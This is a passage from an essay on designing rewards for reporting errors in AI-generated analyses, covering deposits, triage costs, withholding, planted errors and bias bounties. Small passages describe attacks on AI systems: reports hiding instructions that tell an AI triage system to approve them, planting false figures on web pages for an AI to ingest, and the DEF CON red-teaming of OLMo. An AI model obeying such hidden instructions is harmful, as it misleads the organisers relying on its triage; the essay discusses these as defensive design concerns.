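If the reward is $100, sending a report costs $1 and there is no deposit, a report is worth sending when it has more than a 1% chance of being right. Someone could send 100 reports, of which two are right, and make a profit of $100. The organiser would spend $2,000 on checking, at $20 per report, and $200 on rewards to find two errors. A $10 deposit, lost if the report is wrong, would raise the threshold to 10%, and the sender would lose money on this batch.

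Without a deposit, AI makes the problem much worse by lowering $s$. If an AI agent can write and send a report for ten cents, the threshold falls to 0.1%. With a $10 deposit, it would still be about 9%.

A deposit also gives finders a reason to check their own work. Suppose one in twenty of a finder's suspicions is right, and a careful check would reveal which. With no deposit, checking a suspicion saves only the $1 cost of sending a wrong report, so a check is worth at most 95 cents, or about a minute of work at $50 an hour. With a $10 deposit, sending unchecked suspicions loses money, so the finder has to check them or give up. Checking is then worthwhile if it costs less than $4.95 per suspicion, or about six minutes of work.

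In *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) used a mathematical model, not an experiment, to study how hackers divide their time between looking for possible flaws and checking whether they are real. Left alone, hackers in the model check too little, because most of the burden of a false alarm falls on the organiser. Bounty platforms had tried setting a minimum accuracy and limiting how many reports each person could file. These rules encourage checking, but they hold everyone to the same standard, even though some people can check with much less effort than others. The researchers therefore proposed an incentive that lets each hacker choose how much checking to do.

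A deposit has a similar advantage. If the deposit equals the organiser's $20 cost of checking, the finder pays the full cost of a wrong report and can decide whether checking the report first would be cheaper. With a $100 reward, the threshold is 17.5%.

With 46 finders and a $192 reward, duplicate reports reduce the expected payment for correctly reporting an easy error to about $8. To make reporting worthwhile, a finder must then be at least 12% sure of the error if there is no deposit, and 60% sure if there is a $10 deposit, even if the organiser refunds everyone who was right. If the organiser pays only the first finder and keeps the others' deposits, someone who is certain of an easy error loses about $2 on average by reporting it. Deposits should therefore go back to everyone whose report is correct.

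Larger rewards need larger deposits. To keep the threshold at 10% for a $10,000 reward, the organiser would have to ask for about $1,100. Few outsiders would risk that much on someone else's judgement, and those who could afford to may not be the people who know most about the subject.

### Why curl refused to charge

Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 and called it "rather hostile" for a project meant to be open to everyone. When curl ended its bounty, he added that taking money from people in many countries is complicated and that refunds and disputed card payments would create more work. A fee would also keep out some people who had found real flaws.

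The Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, requires anyone who wants to report a flaw to first pay a small fee in Ethereum's currency, which it doesn't refund even if the report is right. With a $10 non-refundable fee and a $100 reward, the threshold would be 11%, almost the same as with a $10 deposit, but honest finders would pay too. The practical objections matter less for Ethereum, because people who look for flaws in it probably already have a wallet for its currency, while a retired statistician who spots a mistake in a housing forecast probably doesn't.

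Destroying the money is a clever feature of the foundation's payment, because an organiser who kept forfeited deposits would make $10 from each rejection, on top of the reward it avoided paying. Giving forfeited deposits to a charity chosen in advance would also remove this extra incentive to reject reports, and would seem less wasteful.

### Evidence, track records and caps

The Ethereum Foundation also demands a working demonstration of each flaw and doesn't reply to reports without one. It has reason to be strict, since it found that most of the flaws its own AI agents reported were false alarms (The Block, 2026, *Ethereum Foundation says AI agents find real bugs*). The curl project likewise asks for code that triggers the problem, because its team would otherwise have to write it.

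Requiring evidence works best when people who are right can produce it easily and people who are wrong will struggle to. A program that crashes curl is evidence of this kind, even though an AI system can now write one from a prompt or two. A long explanation is not, because an AI system can explain a non-existent flaw as fluently as a real one. Stenberg complains that AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines, and asks for a short opening paragraph written by a person. For an analysis, the organiser could ask for the disputed sentence, the passage that contradicts it, and a correction, in no more than 200 words.

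Strict evidence rules can also discourage people from reporting errors. Chris Rudge might not have reported the invented book Deloitte cited if he'd had to search three library catalogues first. MiroMind offers to look for better sources itself, which would help people like Rudge but leaves more work for the organiser.

Penalties for a poor track record don't affect honest newcomers at first. Mozilla may disable the accounts of people who send too many invalid reports, and may pay them less for valid ones. Such penalties discourage invalid reports from people who have a reputation to protect, but Stenberg points out that others can open a new account. HackerOne uses track records to sort reports, sending those from trusted finders to suitable analysts and giving less priority to new accounts that rely entirely on automated tools. An organiser with one published analysis has no track records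 of its own, and the person who knows most about a particular error may be reporting for the first time.

A cap on submissions is easier to run. A finder who has 40 suspected errors but can send only five has a reason to check them and send the best. But a cap stops a good finder from reporting a sixth error, and anyone with several accounts can get around it. A better version would start everyone at five reports and let them send two more for each one the organiser confirms. Someone who is right more than half the time could keep going indefinitely, while someone who is always wrong would cost the organiser at most $100 in checks per account.

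### AI triage

In the first half of 2026, the software company Elastic received over 1,390 reports through its bounty program, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. An engineer typically takes 30 to 60 minutes to check one, so checking them all by hand would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours, or about one person's full-time work over those six months. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes an AI system that does the first check for about $2 a report.

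The system summarises the claim, assesses whether a realistic attacker could use the flaw, and recommends whether to accept or reject it. A second AI process then makes its own assessment before reading the first. If the report seems promising, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary machine. About 70% of reports don't reach this step. A person makes the final decision on each report, but can often do so within minutes.

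Elastic tested the system on 764 old reports and found that it agreed with its engineers 85% of the time. That may be only a modest improvement over rejecting every report, which would have matched the engineers' decisions 75% of the time if they had rejected 75% of the reports. In an earlier test on 300 reports, people had accepted 68% of the reports that the system would have accepted, up from 52% before Elastic adjusted its rules. The share of correct reports that the system would reject matters more to finders, and the agreement rate doesn't show it.

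Bounty platforms offer similar services. HackerOne's AI screens reports sent to Elastic before they reach Elastic's system. HackerOne's *Hai Triage* puts the share of invalid submissions at 60% to 80%, although that page advertises the service.

Much of this would carry over to written analyses, but an organiser running a first bounty would lack Elastic's main advantage, a record of over 3,300 past decisions to learn from. Elastic found that acceptance rates for each type of flaw improved its system more than anything else did. The system also had trouble with persuasive writing. In over 30% of cases, early versions repeated the finder's framing without checking it. That could be a worse problem with prose, because there is often no code to run. A report can also contain hidden instructions telling the AI to approve it, so Elastic doesn't let its system contact finders or close reports.

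AI is probably safest when used to sort reports. It can group duplicates, check that a quoted passage exists, and put the strongest reports first. A person should look at a random sample of the reports it ranks lowest, or the organiser won't know how many real errors the AI is missing.

### Which errors are cheap to confirm

For a bounty on an analysis, the cost of a check depends heavily on the kind of error. The times below are rough guesses for an organiser who receives a well-prepared report:

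| Kind of error | What the finder should send | What the organiser has to do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong calculation | The inputs and the corrected result | Redo the calculation | 6 minutes |
| Bad source | A failed search, or the passage that the analysis misdescribes | Repeat the search or read the passage in context | 15 to 45 minutes |
| False fact | The primary record | Compare the two, and weigh other evidence if it conflicts | 15 minutes to several hours |
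| Broken inference | The premises and a case where they hold but the conclusion fails | Decide whether a reasonable unstated assumption rescues the argument | 1 to 3 hours |
| Material omission | The missing fact and the conclusion it would change | Check the fact and redo the reasoning | 3 hours or more |

If checking costs $50 an hour and 15% of reports are valid, the organiser would spend about $33 on checking for each confirmed calculation error and at least $1,000 for each confirmed omission. A flat $20 deposit would therefore be too high for calculation errors and far too low for omissions. Charging $150 to report an omission would solve that problem in theory, but it would discourage the reports that are hardest for readers to replace. The organiser could instead ask for a short summary first, spend ten minutes reviewing it, and invite a full report only if the omission seems likely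 to matter.

The organiser can make many of these checks easier in advance. If it publishes the spreadsheets and links each claim to the exact passage it relies on, finders can rule out mistaken suspicions themselves, and the organiser can reject a wrong report by pointing to the passage. This helps little with omissions, because there is no passage to link to.

### When the organiser is also the judge

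An organiser who rejects a correct report saves the reward and avoids a public correction. Avoiding the correction may matter much more than saving the reward. The Australian government, for example, sought a refund of A$97,587 from Deloitte, hundreds of times as much as a $100 reward.

Organisers can also be biased towards paying. If their time costs $50 an hour, arguing for more than two hours about a $100 reward costs more than paying it. They may therefore pay doubtful claims to end the argument, which encourages people to send more. A maintainer who writes the newsletter Adventures in Nodeland says that reporters, and increasingly their AI systems, keep escalating until the maintainers give in.

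Overwork can also influence a judge. In October 2026 Stenberg wrote that curl's maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage, and that he aimed to refuse more reports of flaws that don't hurt actual users. That may be a sensible standard, since every published flaw creates work for security teams around the world. But people who report flaws could reasonably worry that the standard depends on how busy the maintainers are.

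curl can decide which flaws in its software get an entry in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, but people can appeal to MITRE, the non-profit that oversees these decisions. One person did so in February 2026, over a bug that could make curl accept the wrong security certificate for a web address beginning with a dot. curl had fixed the bug but thought the danger too remote for an entry. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times and took until 24 June to agree with it, according to Stenberg (2026), in *a CVE dispute*.

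More than four months is a long time to settle one small dispute, but an appeals process can also make an organiser more careful, even if hardly anyone uses it. Stenberg wrote that curl had considered dismissing all low-severity reports, and decided against it partly because somebody else would then add the real flaws to the catalogue.

Making organisers prove their grounds for dismissing a report is cheaper than holding appeals. Immunefi, a bounty platform for blockchain projects, requires the organiser of the bounty on the Firedancer software to give clear evidence before dismissing a report as a duplicate or a known problem. Without that evidence, the report counts as valid. Organisers of bounties on written analyses could easily meet this standard by keeping a dated list of every report they receive.

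Publishing the decisions also helps. curl has long made most rejected reports public, and since 26 October 2026 it has handled minor flaws publicly from the start. Anyone can comment, and the team will reconsider if someone makes a convincing argument (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). This takes little effort and may bring in free help with checking, although finders may not like having their mistakes made public.

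An organiser with a lot to lose should still let somebody else make the final decision on serious errors. It could discourage hopeless appeals by charging a $50 fee and refunding it if the finder wins. With a $100 reward at stake, appealing would then be worthwhile for a finder with at least a one-in-three chance of winning. The organiser should pay the judge a fixed amount in advance, so that the judge's income doesn't depend on the decisions. Judges may be hard to find, since ERROR struggled to recruit qualified reviewers even when it offered to pay them.

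Many finders won't bother to appeal over $100, so the judge should also recheck some rejections at random. If the judge rechecks 10%, the organiser would have to pay at least $1,000 for each wrongful rejection the judge finds, to cancel out the $100 it saves by rejecting a correct report. That penalty would remove the incentive to save on rewards, but not the incentive to hide an error that could cost A$97,587. The judge should recheck every rejected report of an error that serious.

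## When does a finder gain by holding back an error, or by making one?

If the reward for an error is fixed, a finder who delays reporting it earns nothing extra from the bounty, and somebody else may report it first. But waiting can earn the finder more if the reward is going to rise. Organisers have a good reason to raise rewards as the easy errors run out, so finders may come to expect increases.

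Suppose the reward rises by a fraction $g$ each week, and each week there is a chance $\lambda$ that a rival reports the same error. A reward of $v$ today becomes $v(1+g)$ next week, but the finder gets it only with probability $1-\lambda$. Waiting a week therefore pays on average when

$$(1+g)(1-\lambda)>1,\quad\text{or}\quad g>\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}.$$

When both rates are small, the finder gains by waiting roughly as long as $g>\lambda$, where $g$ is the reward's percentage growth rate and $\lambda$ is the rate at which rivals find the error.

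If a $100 reward rises 10% a week and rivals have a 5% chance of finding the error each week, a finder who waits one week gets $104.50 on average. After ten weeks the reward is $259 and there is a 60% chance that nobody else has claimed it, so the average is $155. A cautious finder might still take the $100 to avoid the 40% chance of getting nothing, but one who cares only about the average will wait until the reward stops rising.

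Donald Knuth doubled the reward for bugs in his typesetting program, TeX, every year until he froze it at $327.68. With yearly doubling, a finder gains by holding a bug for a year if the chance that somebody else will report it is below 50%. A single increase can also make waiting worthwhile if finders know it is coming. A finder who knew in advance that Google would more than triple its top reward, and who had a 5% chance each week of losing the bug to a rival, would have gained by holding a top bug for up to 22 weeks.

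### Hard errors are the safest to hold back

If one new person a week searches the analysis in the 100-error example, a rival has a 50% chance each week of finding a given easy error and a 5% chance of finding a given hard one. When the reward rises 10% a week, holding back an easy error for a week turns $100 into $55 on average, so the finder should report it at once. The finder gains by waiting with a hard error, which is the case in the worked example. A rising reward therefore delays reports of the errors that the organiser is least likely to hear about from anyone else.

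Finders can often guess how likely others are to find the same error. Chris Rudge could have assumed that few other readers would recognise that a book Deloitte cited was invented. Someone whose AI system flagged an error should assume that other people's systems will flag it too. Waiting also becomes safer as a bounty gets older, because fewer new people are searching.

### How often two people find the same flaw

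No one seems to have measured how quickly different readers find the same error in a long analysis. Security researchers have measured this for software, and their results differ widely.

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied about 200 exploits, pieces of code that attack a software flaw. A private group they call BUSBY had collected the exploits between 2002 and 2016, when the flaws were not publicly known. Other people made public 0.87% of the flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years.

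The 5.76% is the median of yearly figures that varied a lot. For 127 exploits with usable dates, the same researchers estimated that a flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years on average. Under their assumption of constant risk, this implies about 13% a year. The choice of method can therefore more than double the estimate from a single dataset.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports instead. Their data covered 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption software OpenSSL. At least two different parties had reported 12.7% of these flaws before a fix came out. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the duplicates came within a month of the first report.

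Those figures are corrected from the first version of the study, which gave rates about three percentage points higher for both browsers, partly because it counted repeat reports from the same person and duplicates generated by Google's own testing software. Records can also miss real duplicates. Two groups found OpenSSL's Heartbleed flaw within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL credits only one.

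*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) used reports of all severities for Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. They separated flaws in released versions from flaws in development versions, which mainly testers use. The table converts the results of all three studies into rough weekly rates, so that they can be compared with how fast a reward grows. For the last four rows, the period is the average time developers took to fix a flaw.

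| Study | Flaws | Period | Found again | Rough weekly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | BUSBY's collection | 1 year | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, serious | 1 month | 6.9% | 1.6% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, serious | 1 month | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, released | 81 days | 8.6% | 0.8% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Chromium, development | 12 days | 4.3% | 2.5% |
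| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, released | 74 days | 9.3% | 0.9% |
| Atefi and colleagues | Firefox, development | 103 days | 12.4% | 0.9% |

The weekly rates are crude because they spread the repeat finds evenly over each period, although most come early. But they explain some of the disagreement. Developers fixed flaws in Chromium's development versions in 12 days, which left little time for a second report and made repeat finds seem unlikely. The gap between the two kinds of Firefox flaw disappears when their weekly rates are compared.

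The BUSBY figure is much lower partly because it measures something different. It counts only flaws that a skilled private group already had when an outsider published them, and the two sides may have been looking for different flaws with different methods. Herr and colleagues counted flaws found by any two parties, including Google's own staff and tools, and their data contain only flaws that somebody chose to report. A finder considering withholding an error is in BUSBY's position, so the lower figure may be the better guide, although BUSBY's experts were probably better than most at finding obscure flaws.

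A finder who holds back a serious flaw may also run less risk that someone else will report it first. The bounty company Bugcrowd told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe flaws were found more than once, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two tiers. If errors in analyses follow the same pattern, finders can hold back the most important ones longest.

AI has probably raised all of these rates. Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, said that separate groups using language models were reporting the same flaw before its planned publication date. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in the file-sharing software Samba now had more than one report. This informal estimate from one project suggests that holding back an error is becoming riskier if common AI tools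 can find it, but not if finding it takes knowledge the tools lack.

### Falling rewards and closing dates

An organiser can remove the reason to wait by reducing the reward over time. But this also penalises honest finders who come late or need weeks to check a difficult argument. A $100 reward that falls 5% a week is worth $60 after ten weeks and $26 after six months. Hard errors tend to take the longest to find, so finders would be paid least for them.

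It also conflicts with the need to pay more as errors become scarce. An organiser could resolve this conflict by promising that if the reward goes up, everyone who has already reported an error will get the difference. Nobody would then gain by waiting for an increase, and honest finders would lose nothing, but the promise is expensive. In the 100-error example, raising the reward from $31 to $192 would add about $10,300 for the 64 errors already reported.

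A closing date forces anyone who wants the reward to report by then. But if the reward rises until that date, many of the withheld reports will arrive on the last day, making them harder to triage and leaving the errors uncorrected until then. An expert who first reads the analysis a week after the closing date gets nothing. A closing date might also have prevented the only error reports that Garrett Lisi's offer ever brought in.

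Cutting the reward once, on a schedule announced at the start, seems better than lowering it steadily or ending it completely. If the reward is $100 for the first six weeks and $50 after that, nobody can earn more from the bounty by holding back an error, and someone who finds one six months later still gets $50.

### Proving who was first

Blockchain programmers have studied withholding more closely than most, because someone who finds a flaw in a smart contract may be able to steal its money. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) describes a bounty that makes waiting risky. The system runs several independently written versions of the same contract. If an input produces different results in different versions, the contract stops and automatically pays whoever supplied that input. A thief can take the contract's money only by finding a flaw that affects every version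 in the same way.

Someone who finds a flaw in one version can claim the bounty or stay quiet and look for a flaw in all of them. Suppose this person works as fast as all the honest finders combined, and flaws in every version are $G$ times rarer than flaws in at least one. The chance of finding the rare kind before an honest finder claims the bounty is $1/(G+1)$. If the contract holds an amount $B$, claiming the bounty is the better choice when

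$$\text{bounty}>\frac{B}{G+1}.$$

Data from an old NASA experiment with independently written programs give a $G$ of about 4,400 for three versions. At that rate, a bounty of about $2,300 would protect $10 million.

That calculation assumes a withholder loses everything if somebody else claims first. On a blockchain, however, people can see a claim before it becomes final and pay a higher fee to have their own processed first. A withholder can therefore keep a flaw secret until a rival files a claim, then pay to get ahead of it. Waiting no longer carries any risk, so the small bounty no longer encourages early reporting.

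A cryptographic commitment solves part of this problem by letting finders prove they had a finding by a certain date without revealing it at the time. The finder adds a long random string to the report and puts both through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code. The finder publishes the code immediately, and the report and the string later. Anyone can then run the same function and check that it produces the same code, which it wouldn't if the report had been changed. The random string stops people from working out the report early by hashing likely complaints and comparing the codes.

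This prevents copying, because a copier can't produce a code dated before the report came out. It doesn't stop a withholder who already knows the flaw and can submit a commitment as soon as a rival's appears. Breidenbach and colleagues therefore disguise each commitment as an ordinary payment to a new address, so the withholder doesn't know that a rival has made one. Each commitment also requires a deposit, which makes it expensive to keep one ready at all times. In their example, the bounty is $100,000, the contest lasts a week, and finders have about 25 minutes to reveal each commitment. A deposit of $278 is enough to make the strategy lose money, because keeping a commitment running all week would cost about $112,000.

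A bounty on a written analysis doesn't need disguised payments if finders send their reports privately. An ordinary cryptographic commitment could still help a finder who suspects the organiser of falsely claiming to have already known about an error. The organiser could also make a commitment, by publishing a code for its private list of known errors. Gersbach and colleagues suggest the same method for proving that an organiser planted a bug on purpose.

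But commitments can make withholding easier. If the date of the code determines who was first, a finder can publish a code on the first day and wait for months without risking the reward. The organiser should give finders no more than a day or two to reveal the report, and pay the reward that applied when they made the commitment. Honest finders would also need a simple form that creates the code for them, since many people who can spot a bad housing forecast have never used a hash function, and anyone who loses the random string can no longer prove that the code matches their report.

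### When an error is worth more elsewhere

Even a perfectly designed reward schedule won't help if someone else offers much more. Breidenbach and colleagues say that critical software flaws can sell for ten to a hundred times the bounty. In 2018, Apple paid at most $200,000 for a flaw, while the broker Zerodium reportedly offered $1.5 million for certain attacks on iPhones.

A wrong figure in a pension forecast may be valuable to people who want to discredit the forecast, though criminals have no use for it. An opponent of the policy might hold the error back until the morning of a vote, when the organiser has no time to respond. A journalist might save it for a longer article. A $100 reward won't persuade either of them to report it sooner, and even $10,000 might not.

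The organiser can at least let critics have both the money and the publicity by paying for errors they have already published. A rule that finders must keep quiet until the organiser responds would drive away honest people who want credit, and a critic planning an attack would ignore it.

Traders can also make money from errors. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply after the price falls. Said (2025) recounts in *Bounty Hunters for Science* that short sellers betting against a drug company paid the scientist who exposed doctored images in the work of Hoau-Yan Wang, an influential Alzheimer's researcher. Wang's work had led to a drug tested on 2,000 patients. Short sellers also helped expose doctored images in another famous Alzheimer's paper, by Sylvain Lesné.

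Those cases involved misconduct rather than honest mistakes, but the incentive would be similar if an AI-generated analysis had moved a company's share price. A short seller who sells $1 million of borrowed shares makes $50,000 if the price drops 5%. Short sellers have a reason to keep the error quiet until they have sold the shares, and then a strong reason to publicise it. The delay may be only days or weeks, and the profit can pay for a search that a $100 reward would not. Banning traders from the bounty would therefore achieve little. Asking finders to declare any financial interest would take honest ones a minute and would warn the organiser that a report might be exaggerated.

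### Payment caps and split claims

Organisers cause some withholding through their own payment rules. Under MiroMind's payment caps, a subscriber who found 30 errors in the first week would earn $500 by reporting them all at once, but $3,000 by reporting five a month for six months if nobody else found them. If rivals had a 5% chance each week of finding each unreported error, they would report about ten of the 30 first, and the subscriber would still earn about $2,000. Meanwhile, the company would not learn of some errors until months after its customer found them.

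Removing the cap solves this without hurting honest finders. An organiser that needs to spread out its spending could accept every report immediately and pay for some of them in later months. A limit on total spending also encourages people to report early, because the money may run out while they wait. However, latecomers may do good work and not be paid for it.

Finders can also try to turn one error into several rewards. The organiser can prevent the simplest version by treating all reports that need the same correction as one error, but a finder can still report parts of the error at different times. In the example of the city with the wrong population, a finder could report the population in January and wait for the organiser to correct it. If the organiser doesn't redo the passenger forecast that relied on the old figure, the finder could report the forecast in February as a new error.

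The organiser could refuse to pay the same person again for a consequence of an error they have already reported, but pay anyone else who reports it. It could also add a bonus of perhaps 30% for a first report that traces all the consequences. The finder would then earn $130 for a complete report in January and $100 for an incomplete one.

Both rules disadvantage honest finders. A person who only notices the bad forecast a month later gets nothing for it. The bonus also tempts people to delay a report while they complete it, and somebody with a spare half hour can't compete with somebody who has a free week. Letting finders add to a report for 48 hours after sending it would remove most of the reason to delay.

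### Provoked errors

When people can ask an AI system anything they like, they can keep asking until it makes a mistake that earns them a reward. A MiroMind subscriber could ask questions they already knew the answers to and report the wrong responses. If the system got 2% of them wrong, 250 questions would be enough to reach the monthly cap. An AI agent could write the questions and check the answers.

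MiroMind's rule against misleading prompts doesn't exclude a clear question about an obscure subject. Its repeat tests eliminate flukes, but someone can still pass them by looking for questions that the system always gets wrong. These are real mistakes, and the company may be glad to learn about them. But the number of claims would depend on how hard people had tried to provoke mistakes, so it would be a poor measure of how often the system misleads ordinary users. This is one argument for capping a bounty on a chatbot, and it doesn't apply to a bounty on a document.

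Nobody can add a mistake to a fixed, published analysis by asking the AI system another question. But the organiser has to finish the text before announcing the bounty, because someone who knew the topic in advance could put a false figure on a web page that the system was likely to read, then claim the reward when the figure appeared in the analysis. Outsiders get the same opportunity again if the organiser uses AI to revise the text after each round of comments, so the organiser should check each revision and publish it as a new fixed version.

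### Planted errors

Freezing the text at publication doesn't stop an insider from planting an error beforehand. An employee who edits the analysis could change a number, tell a friend where it is, and split the reward. The organiser would gain nothing by secretly planting errors, because it pays the rewards, but the employee would profit at the organiser's expense.

An insider who plants an error and takes half of a $100 reward makes $50. If there is a 1% chance of getting caught and losing a job worth $80,000, the expected loss is $800, so planting the error isn't worthwhile. With a $10,000 reward, the insider's half is $5,000, which is more than the expected loss. Paying more for errors that change the main conclusion, as Ruben Arslan does, is sensible for honest finders, but it also makes the most harmful errors the most profitable to plant.

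An insider who notices a real error during the final review could also leave it in and tip off a friend, which would be hard to tell apart from carelessness. An AI-generated analysis offers an especially good excuse because people expect AI systems to invent sources, and few would ask who had added a particular one.

The best protection is probably a complete record of how the analysis was made. If the organiser keeps the AI system's prompts, source files and original output, along with every later edit and the name of the person who made it, the organiser can trace each expensive error to its origin. Honest finders don't have to do anything extra. The record won't expose an insider who merely left an error in, but a pattern may emerge if the same reviewer keeps missing errors that the same outsider keeps finding.

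Judging finders by their reports alone is riskier. A finder who reports one very obscure error and none of the easy ones looks like someone with inside information. Rudge might have looked like that too. An organiser who withheld payment for that reason would often punish specialists for knowing their subject.

Most organisers will want to bar their own staff, contractors and close relatives from collecting rewards. That stops employees who would cheat by claiming rewards in their own names, but not those who have a trusted friend claim for them. It also excludes honest people. The contractor who supplied the data may be the first to see that the analysis misuses them, and a broad ban on anyone who knows the staff could exclude half of a small academic field.

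Said would do nearly the opposite and pay insiders more. He wants a government bounty for exposing scientific fraud, with rewards that reflect the risks students and junior researchers take when they report their supervisors. He points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. An employee who reports that a manager ordered a false conclusion takes a similar risk, and a ban on insiders would leave that employee with no reward.

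A narrower ban would do less damage. Staff could claim rewards for errors in analyses they had never worked on or seen before publication. They could report errors in their own work without payment, or take evidence of deliberate falsification to an outside judge, who could grant a whistleblower's reward. Before granting one, the judge would have to check the editing record in case the whistleblower had planted the evidence.

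## How can an organiser reward faults that are matters of judgement?

An analysis can be faulty without containing a false sentence. It may cite mostly the studies that suit its conclusion, state guesses as certainties, or leave out the most important fact. People can disagree in good faith about all of these, which is probably why MiroMind won't pay for matters of opinion and Ruben Arslan gives only a beer for a missing citation. The best evidence on how to reward such faults comes from bias bounties, which pay outsiders to find unfair or harmful behaviour in AI systems, even though there is no agreed test for that behaviour either.

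### Twitter's image-cropping contest

In 2020 users noticed that Twitter's software for cropping photo previews tended to choose white faces over Black ones. The company also found racial and gender biases in it, and by May 2021 had moved away from using it. That summer Twitter (2021) gave outsiders the model and its code for a week and asked them to find harms that its own researchers had missed.

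Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team behind Twitter's AI bias contest, said the hardest task was writing the scoring rubric. Researchers had described many kinds of harm, but the team found very little work that broke those harms into items and gave each a value, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021).

Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) describe the team's final rubric in *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*. An entry earned points for the type of harm it showed, with more for stereotyping or under-representing people than for hurting their reputation or income. Harms from ordinary photos earned more than harms that required a doctored image. Four judges then adjusted the score for how severe the harm was, how many users it affected and how likely it was. They also gave credit for creativity and a convincing demonstration.

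Bogdan Kulynych, a PhD student, won the $3,500 first prize. He generated artificial faces, altered them slightly, and recorded how each alteration changed the model's estimate of what would catch a viewer's eye. Making the skin lighter, warmer or higher in contrast raised a face's score in 37% of cases, ZDNet reported. Making the features more stereotypically feminine raised it in about 25%, and making the face younger or slimmer raised it in 18%.

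The company HALT AI won $1,000 for showing that the model cropped out elderly and disabled people (Engadget, *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*). The $500 third prize went to an entry showing that the model favoured Latin script over Arabic in bilingual memes. 9to5Mac reported that another entrant won $1,000 for the most innovative entry, which found a preference for light-skinned emoji. Another $1,000 prize went to the finding that applied most generally.

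Kulynych's method suited the rubric well. Because he altered faces systematically, he could show how often each kind of change mattered, which he couldn't have done with just 20 examples of bad crops. But Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so outsiders can't tell how much each criterion counted.

The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harm from AI, criticised that secrecy. It also objected that giving more points for harms that affect more users discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. A bounty on a written analysis would have the same problem if the organiser counted affected sentences. A slightly boastful tone throughout would then score higher than a single slanted paragraph that determines the recommendation. It would be better to count the affected conclusions.

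Twitter took little risk with this contest, since it had already published the flaws it knew about and mostly retired the software. The contest therefore doesn't show how a company would treat embarrassing findings about a product it still relied on.

### Paying for an improvement that works

*An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) proposes a way to reward finders of bias without a panel of judges. A finder has to submit both a rule that picks out a group of cases on which a model does badly and a new model that does better on that group.

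The organiser tests the old and new models on held-out data (cases with known answers that the finders haven't seen). If the group makes up a share $\mu$ of all cases and the new model lowers the error rate within it by $\Delta$, the overall error rate falls by $\mu\Delta$. If that reduction is big enough, the organiser uses the new model for the group and keeps the old one for all other cases.

Students tried this in 2022 on predictions from US census data. One team's first improvement was a new model for men, who made up 52.4% of cases. It cut the error rate among men from 28.7% to 17.3%, so the overall rate fell by

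$$0.524\times0.113\approx0.059,$$

or from 28.0% to 22.0%.

Finders have to submit a rule instead of a list of bad predictions because anyone can pick a few dozen mistakes out of a model that is nearly always right. They also have to submit a better model because some cases are hard for any model. For example, a face recognition system will do badly on blurry photos, but that isn't a fault if no other system could do better.

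Suppose $\varepsilon$ is the smallest gain the organiser cares about. Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the organiser will accept every gain of at least $\varepsilon$ and none below $\varepsilon/2$. Since the error rate can't fall below zero, there can be at most $2/\varepsilon$ updates. At the end, either the model is close to the best possible or no participant can find a big enough improvement. A further step restores an earlier model for a group if a later update makes predictions for that group noticeably worse.

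The organiser can also cap the total payout in advance by paying in proportion to the reduction in the error rate. At $1,000 per percentage point, the payout for a model that starts with a 28% error rate can't exceed $28,000.

The proof needs a lot of held-out data. If finders make up to $U$ submissions and the organiser accepts a probability $\delta$ that the guarantee fails, the number of cases must be at least

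$$n\ge\frac{65\ln(2U/\delta)}{\varepsilon^3}.$$

With 10,000 submissions, a 5% chance of failure and an $\varepsilon$ of ten percentage points, the test needs more than 800,000 cases. Doubling the number of submissions raises that number by only about 5%, but halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by eight. The cases must also represent the people the model will be used on, because the test can't reveal bias against a group that is missing from the data.

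*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger trial that followed in 2023. About 45 student teams, working for course marks instead of money, made 6,914 submissions, of which about 20 improved the shared model. One team automated its search and sent in 3,137 submissions, which delayed everyone else's. Excluding that team, and counting improvements to teams' own models as well, the organisers accepted 25.8% of the submissions that students had worked out by hand and 13.6% of the automated ones.

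The organisers recommended daily limits on submissions and rewards that grow as improvements become harder to find. The limits seem sensible, but growing rewards would give finders a reason to hold back improvements.

Paying in proportion to the gain also undervalues improvements for small groups. The last of the 2022 team's 15 improvements cut a group's error rate from 56% to 32%, but the group was only 0.09% of all cases. That improvement would have earned less than 1/250 as much as the one for men.

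If a finder objects to a report's tone, the organiser can ask them to describe a pattern, and then look for it in sentences the finder didn't choose. The organiser has no held-out data for tone, because nobody has a list of correct words to compare the report with.

### Changing the rules at DEF CON

In August 2024, at the hacking conference DEF CON, 495 people spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. They had to learn to show patterns in the model's flaws. They filed 200 reports and earned $7,400 of the $10,000 on offer (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, *To Err is AI*, 2024).

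The institute first published a deliberately overstated description of what OLMo was meant to do. A panel then judged whether each reported flaw was important, was supported by the evidence, and contradicted the description. This gave the panel a more definite question than whether an answer was bad.

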